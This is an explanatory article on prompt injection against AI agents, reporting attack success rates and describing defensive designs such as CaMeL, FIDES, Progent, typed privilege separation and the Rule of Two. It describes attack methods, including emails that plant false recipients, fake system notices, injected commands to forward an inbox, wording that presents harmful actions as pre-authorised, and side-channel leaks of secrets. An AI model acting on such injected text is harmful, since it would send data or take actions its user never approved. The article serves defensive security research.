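
The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each resisted the full attack in only one of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon did far better than the rest, but the swarm still steered it in 34 scenarios.

Stronger attackers did better, though most of the evidence comes from one attacker, Gemini 4 Argon. On average, the seven target models resisted in 42.1% of scenarios when the attacker was Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash, 38.7% when it was 3.8 Flash, and 23.1% when it was Argon. Testing Argon as a target with only the three Flash models would have found no successful attack within 150 queries.

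The swarm's attacks also succeeded more often when it could learn from one scenario to the next. When Argon attacked with a fixed collection of strategies, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 queries in 34% of scenarios. When Argon started with no strategies but could add each success to the collection, that figure fell to 5%. Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker could read the defending model's private reasoning. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, this access lowered resistance from 100% to 92% when Argon was the defender, and from 73% to 61% when the defender was Gemini 3.8 Flash itself.

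The repeated-attempt formula can underestimate the success of attackers who learn from earlier attempts. Attacks on Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries. At a constant success rate per query, that would rise to about 26% within 320 queries, but the actual figure was 34%. With only 100 scenarios, some of that gap may be due to chance.

Several features of the test make it hard to apply these figures to real products. The researchers switched off the defences that Google places outside its Gemini models. The harmless goals probably raise the success rate, since a model that would refuse to send money to a stranger may still agree to log a heart rate. In the headline result, Argon also attacked itself, and an attacker might succeed more often against a copy of itself than against an equally capable model from another company. The Flash results show little sign of such an advantage.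 For instance, Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted its own attacks slightly more often than those from the older 3.6 Flash.

A smaller experiment used AgentDojo's harmful goals and left the outside defences on. GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with up to 25 queries per case and succeeded in six of 80 cases, while an existing open-source attacker succeeded in two. In the main test, attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash had succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios. The outside defences may account for much of the difference, but the smaller experiment also used a weaker attacker, a smaller query budget and harmful goals, and the researchers did not vary these factors one at a time.

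## Limiting what a steered model can do

Google DeepMind's swarm steered even Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model in its test, in about a third of scenarios. A developer may therefore assume that an attacker can steer any model that reads untrusted content, and build the surrounding software so that such a model can't cause a consequential action, such as sending an email, paying a bill or deleting a file. The inseparability theorem doesn't apply to this approach because software outside the model makes the final decision.

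### Noninterference and labels

Most of these designs draw on information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s. Its central property is noninterference. Let *t* be the trusted input to an agent, such as the user's request, *u* the untrusted input, such as web pages and emails, and *D*(*t*, *u*) the consequential actions that follow. Noninterference requires

*D*(*t*, *u*) = *D*(*t*, *u*′)

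for every request *t* and every pair of untrusted inputs *u* and *u*′. However the attacker searches for *u*, he can't change what the agent does. In the language of control, each request leaves him a reachable set with only one member. Under random decoding, *D* is a probability distribution over actions, and the two distributions must be equal.

Practical systems usually aim for a weaker version, in which untrusted input may also affect whether the program finishes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a limit on how much influence this allows. If the program fails to finish 3% of the time under both *u* and *u*′, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most three percentage points.

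The same definition protects secrets. In that case the secret varies, and whatever outsiders can see has to stay the same.

Software enforces such rules by attaching labels to values. An integrity label records whether an attacker could have influenced a value, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Anything computed from a trusted and an untrusted value is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Cy may read one document, and Ben, Cy and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cy may read a summary of both.

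Labels spread quickly through language models because software can't reliably determine which parts of the context shaped a reply. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) therefore give each reply the combined label of everything in the context. Once an ordinary agent has read a stranger's email, all its later decisions count as untrusted. A strict policy would then stop it from acting, so the model that chooses the actions has to avoid reading the email.

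### CaMeL on one email task

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in April 2023 as a way to limit what a steered model can do. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Its answers go into variables that the privileged model can refer to by name without seeing the contents. For example, the privileged model can have the software display a summary of an email without reading either the email or the summary.

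CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) adds labels and policies to this pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a short plan for sending a message to explain how CaMeL works. In a similar task, Mira asks her agent to find Bob's address in her inbox and email him that the meeting is at three.

1. The privileged model receives Mira's request but none of her emails. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, with steps to read the inbox, get Bob's address from the quarantined model and send him the message.
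2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It fetches the emails and labels them as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns a value in the form of an email address. The interpreter stores it with a label that records where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before sending the message, the interpreter passes the tool call, its arguments and their labels to a policy, a function that returns "allow" or "deny".

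Suppose a prankster has sent Mira an email with instructions for AI assistants to empty her calendar. These instructions may steer the quarantined model, but that model has no tools, and the plan has no step that deletes anything.

A cleverer prankster gives his own address as Bob's new one. The quarantined model returns the false address, and the system follows the plan exactly but sends the message to the wrong person. The dual-model pattern can't prevent this, which is why CaMeL also checks labels. A policy against untrusted recipients would stop the message. But Bob's real address also comes from the inbox, so the policy would block that too, and Mira would have to confirm the address or type it herself.

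*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. It needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) quotes a lower completion rate of 67%.

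Policy checks reduce task completion more for some kinds of task than for others, which an average over all tasks doesn't show. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with the policy checks on as with them off. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a file and act on what it finds. Costa and colleagues report that the right actions depend on the data in 44% of the banking tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

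CaMeL also checks each call only when the plan reaches it, so an agent may work for a long time before a policy blocks its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts. In one of their examples, a security agent must get approval before it cuts a computer off from the network. If any path through the plan skips the approval, the checker returns that path and the privileged model revises the plan. The checker handles loops conservatively, so it may reject some safe plans.

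### What CaMeL leaves open

An attacker can still put false data into a permitted plan. Suppose Mira asks the agent to send Bob a summary of this week's emails and types his address herself. The recipient is trusted, so a policy that checks only the recipient allows the call whatever the summary contains. One hostile email could make the quarantined model leave out a deadline or return an empty summary, which gives the attacker some control over what the message says in Mira's name, though not over who receives it.

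He can also try to steer Mira. Tallam and Miller give the example of a document with a fake system notice telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address. If the agent repeats the notice in its summary, an employee may follow it. CaMeL's developers exclude attacks like this, where hostile text only produces misleading text. They also assume that the user's request is safe, so if Mira pastes a stranger's message into her request, the privileged model will read it.

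Secrets can leak through the order and number of actions. If a plan fetches a public web page once for every unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the requests in the server log. Garby and colleagues found a subtler leak. A plan sets a flag to "true", then changes it to "false" only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL never marks the flag as secret. A later step sends an email only if the flag is still true, so the recipient learns that the balance is high.

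This leak reveals one bit, but they found a second leak that an attacker could repeat. CaMeL retries a plan after a policy blocks it, and whether the policy blocks it can depend on a secret. Repeated attempts could therefore reveal the whole secret, one bit at a time. An attacker who can't influence the plan would have to wait for an ordinary plan with one of these weaknesses, so the leaks probably matter less in practice than false data does.

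Garby and colleagues closed both leaks in a small programming language for agents and used a proof checker to verify that the language satisfies their version of noninterference. Attacks on their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks, and the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policies. The proof covers how labels spread, but someone still has to assign the right labels and write sensible policies.

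### FIDES: one step at a time

In FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, the planning model chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent, so it doesn't need a complete plan in advance. When a tool returns data, the software hides only the parts whose labels are stricter than the context's current label. The planner may therefore see the dates in a list of emails, with variables in place of the subjects and bodies.

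A tool call must satisfy two policies before it runs. A consequential action requires a trusted context, and every recipient of a piece of information must have permission to read it.

Some tasks require giving the planner information from untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES has the quarantined model answer yes or no and shows the planner only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a hidden variable, which goes straight to the calendar. A stranger's email can therefore affect whether an event is created, so the system no longer satisfies noninterference. However, the stranger has only one bit of influence over the planner.

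Costa and colleagues accept this kind of compromise for secrets too. FIDES stops the agent from copying a secret to someone who isn't allowed to read it, but the agent can still reveal information about the secret through its choice of tools. They argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because it would block almost every visible action once the agent had read anything secret.

The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that agents built on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

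| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completes many of the tasks that the policies stop an ordinary agent from completing. The exception is travel tasks, where the policies rarely interfered and GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

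After Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, AgentDojo's attack succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without policies, 21 times against FIDES without policies and never against FIDES with policies. However, they had labelled every field that any AgentDojo attack uses as untrusted, and a company has no list of the places where attackers will write. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

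### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows. This is a simpler approach that doesn't track where values came from. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

In Progent's main example, the user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the rule-writing model proposes letting the agent read emails and post messages. After the agent looks up the right Slack account, the rule-writing model limits posting to that account. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent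 to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

The rule-writing model reads some of the same hostile text as the agent, so an attacker may be able to steer it too. Progent therefore compares each proposed list of rules *P*′ with the current list *P*. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that *P* allows. If

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

the new rules allow nothing that the old ones did not, and they take effect automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval. A solver, a program that decides questions of logic, makes this comparison without using a language model.

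On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent. On another benchmark, ASB, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. Progent hardly lowered the agents' usefulness on either. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check blocked nothing and the low rates depended on how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

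*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that hostile tool results may loosen Progent's rules through the update mechanism. The solver can detect the change, but somebody still has to reject it. Progent also can't stop attacks that use only permitted calls, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

| Design | What it enforces | What an attacker may still do |
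|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern | The model that chooses actions never reads untrusted text | Change the values used in a correct plan |
| CaMeL | The same separation, plus a policy on the labels of each call's arguments | Change values that the policy accepts |
| FIDES | A trusted context for consequential calls, and permitted readers for information sent out | Change hidden values, or choose between a few short answers |
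| Progent | A rule that allows each tool and its arguments | Misuse any call that the rules allow |

### An attack written for Progent

Developers of these systems have mostly tested them with fixed attacks, as developers of filters and trained models did before adaptive attacks defeated those defences. AutoDojo's results were encouraging for defences that restrict actions, but its attacker had no information about which defence it faced. Shi and colleagues also attacked the rule-writing model in their own system, Progent. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues independently repeated this kind of test with an attack written specifically for Progent.

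They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to act as the agent and to write the rules. They took the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings and paired each task with every attacker goal in that setting. The standard attack was one of AgentDojo's templates. Their own attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, hoping the rule-writing model would permit it. They ran the experiment three times, and the table gives the average success rates for one injection per pair.

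| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, attack written for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held up, but the attack was probably weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the attack's gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey, but they didn't check this by trying the same wording on the undefended agent. The attack also used a single handwritten template, whereas the search that defeated most filters could revise each injection hundreds of times. The office tasks provide no evidence about Progent, because the small model ignored those injections even without a defence.

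On this model, the defence reduced the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues had found little loss with GPT-4o, so the small model may have written worse rules. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this kind of design, but they describe their result as preliminary and say that a stronger attack could still succeed.

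### Shrinking the control input

In Jacob and colleagues' type-directed privilege separation, the quarantined model converts untrusted text into numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a fixed list. The privileged model receives information from the text only as these values.

Fixed-choice fields give an attacker far fewer possible control inputs than free text does. Ten fields with four options each allow about a million combinations (20 bits), and a developer could test the privileged model on every one of them for a given request. A hundred free tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations (about 1,660 bits), which is too many to test.

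This calculation requires every field to have a limited range. Jacob and colleagues permit any integer because they reason that a number can't contain a command, but a long enough integer could encode a whole paragraph. Setting a maximum prevents this. In their shopping agent, for example, the quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. This leaves a reviewer 121 possible control inputs, or about 7 bits. The privileged model sees only the median scores and the number of reviews, so one hostile review among many has little effect.

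They also built a scheduling agent, which receives the other person's suggested times as choices from a list of slots. Their bug-fixing agent receives the type of bug and the numbers of the suspect files and lines instead of the original report.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
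| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

These attacks used one fixed injection for each agent, but the zero success rates don't depend only on its wording, because no injected text can reach the privileged model. False values can still reach it, so a hostile bug report could direct the agent to the wrong file, and a group of fake reviewers could raise a product's median score. Jacob and colleagues don't count false data as prompt injection, so their attack success rates don't measure this risk.

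The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes because the wording of a bug report often helps to explain the fault. The loss would be greater on tasks where outside text has to determine the action. A landlord's new rent could pass through as a number, although a forged notice could still give the wrong amount. A to-do list that could contain any request can't be reduced to a fixed list of choices unless the developer has foreseen every item. Even for suitable tasks, choosing the fields can take considerable testing, as it did for Jacob and colleagues with bug fixing.

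### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers who don't want to build labels or a second model can limit which abilities they combine in an agent. In June 2025 Willison used the name "lethal trifecta" for the most dangerous combination, in which an agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then plant a command in the content that makes the agent collect the data and send it to them. EchoLeak worked this way, using an image in Copilot's answer to send the data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

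Meta extended the idea in October 2025 with its Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes the state of something or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Counting changes of state also covers harm that the trifecta leaves out, such as an injection that deletes a user's files without sending anything to the attacker.

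Both rules are easy to apply before anyone writes code, but neither makes an agent safe from all injections. Suppose Mira's agent can read web pages and add calendar entries, but can't see her existing appointments. It has only two of Meta's three properties, yet the prankster can still make it add a kazoo reminder. The rules also treat each ability as either present or absent. They put an agent that may email only Mira's accountant in the same category as one that may email anyone, although the second gives an attacker far more choice. Progent's rules can express that difference.

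### Asking the user

Most of these designs require a human to confirm an action when the system can't determine whether it is safe. This lets Mira approve Bob's real address even though it came from an untrusted email, but it also means the defence depends partly on her attention.

People who see many approval requests tend to approve them without reading. Costa and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue, and add that attackers can use social engineering to win approval. If Mira's last 200 requests were genuine, she has little reason to examine the next one closely. Progent's test with manual approval suggests that careful review can work, but someone reviewing rules in a security experiment is probably more alert than an employee clearing a full inbox.

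A developer can reduce the number of approval requests. On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's rule changes were expansions that would need approval. Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk. The agent could read public data freely, but it would need a quick confirmation to change the user's own files based on untrusted data, and stronger approval to make payments or send external emails.

If the steered model writes the explanation in the request, it may describe a payment to the attacker as the monthly rent. Ordinary software should instead display the exact recipient and amount from the tool call. Mira still has to know whether an unfamiliar account number belongs to her landlord.

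### From prototypes to products

The evidence for these designs comes more from experiments than from everyday products. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, two popular toolkits for building agents, and to OpenHands, a finished agent product. In each case, the attack success rate on a version of AgentDojo fell to around 1%. These tests show that developers can add Progent to existing agents with few changes, but they do not show whether any company relies on it.

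CaMeL is harder to adopt because the developer has to rebuild the agent around its interpreter. Microsoft's researchers have published the code for FIDES with a tutorial, and Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed version without naming a product. Jacob and colleagues built their three agents to study the security problem, not as complete products.
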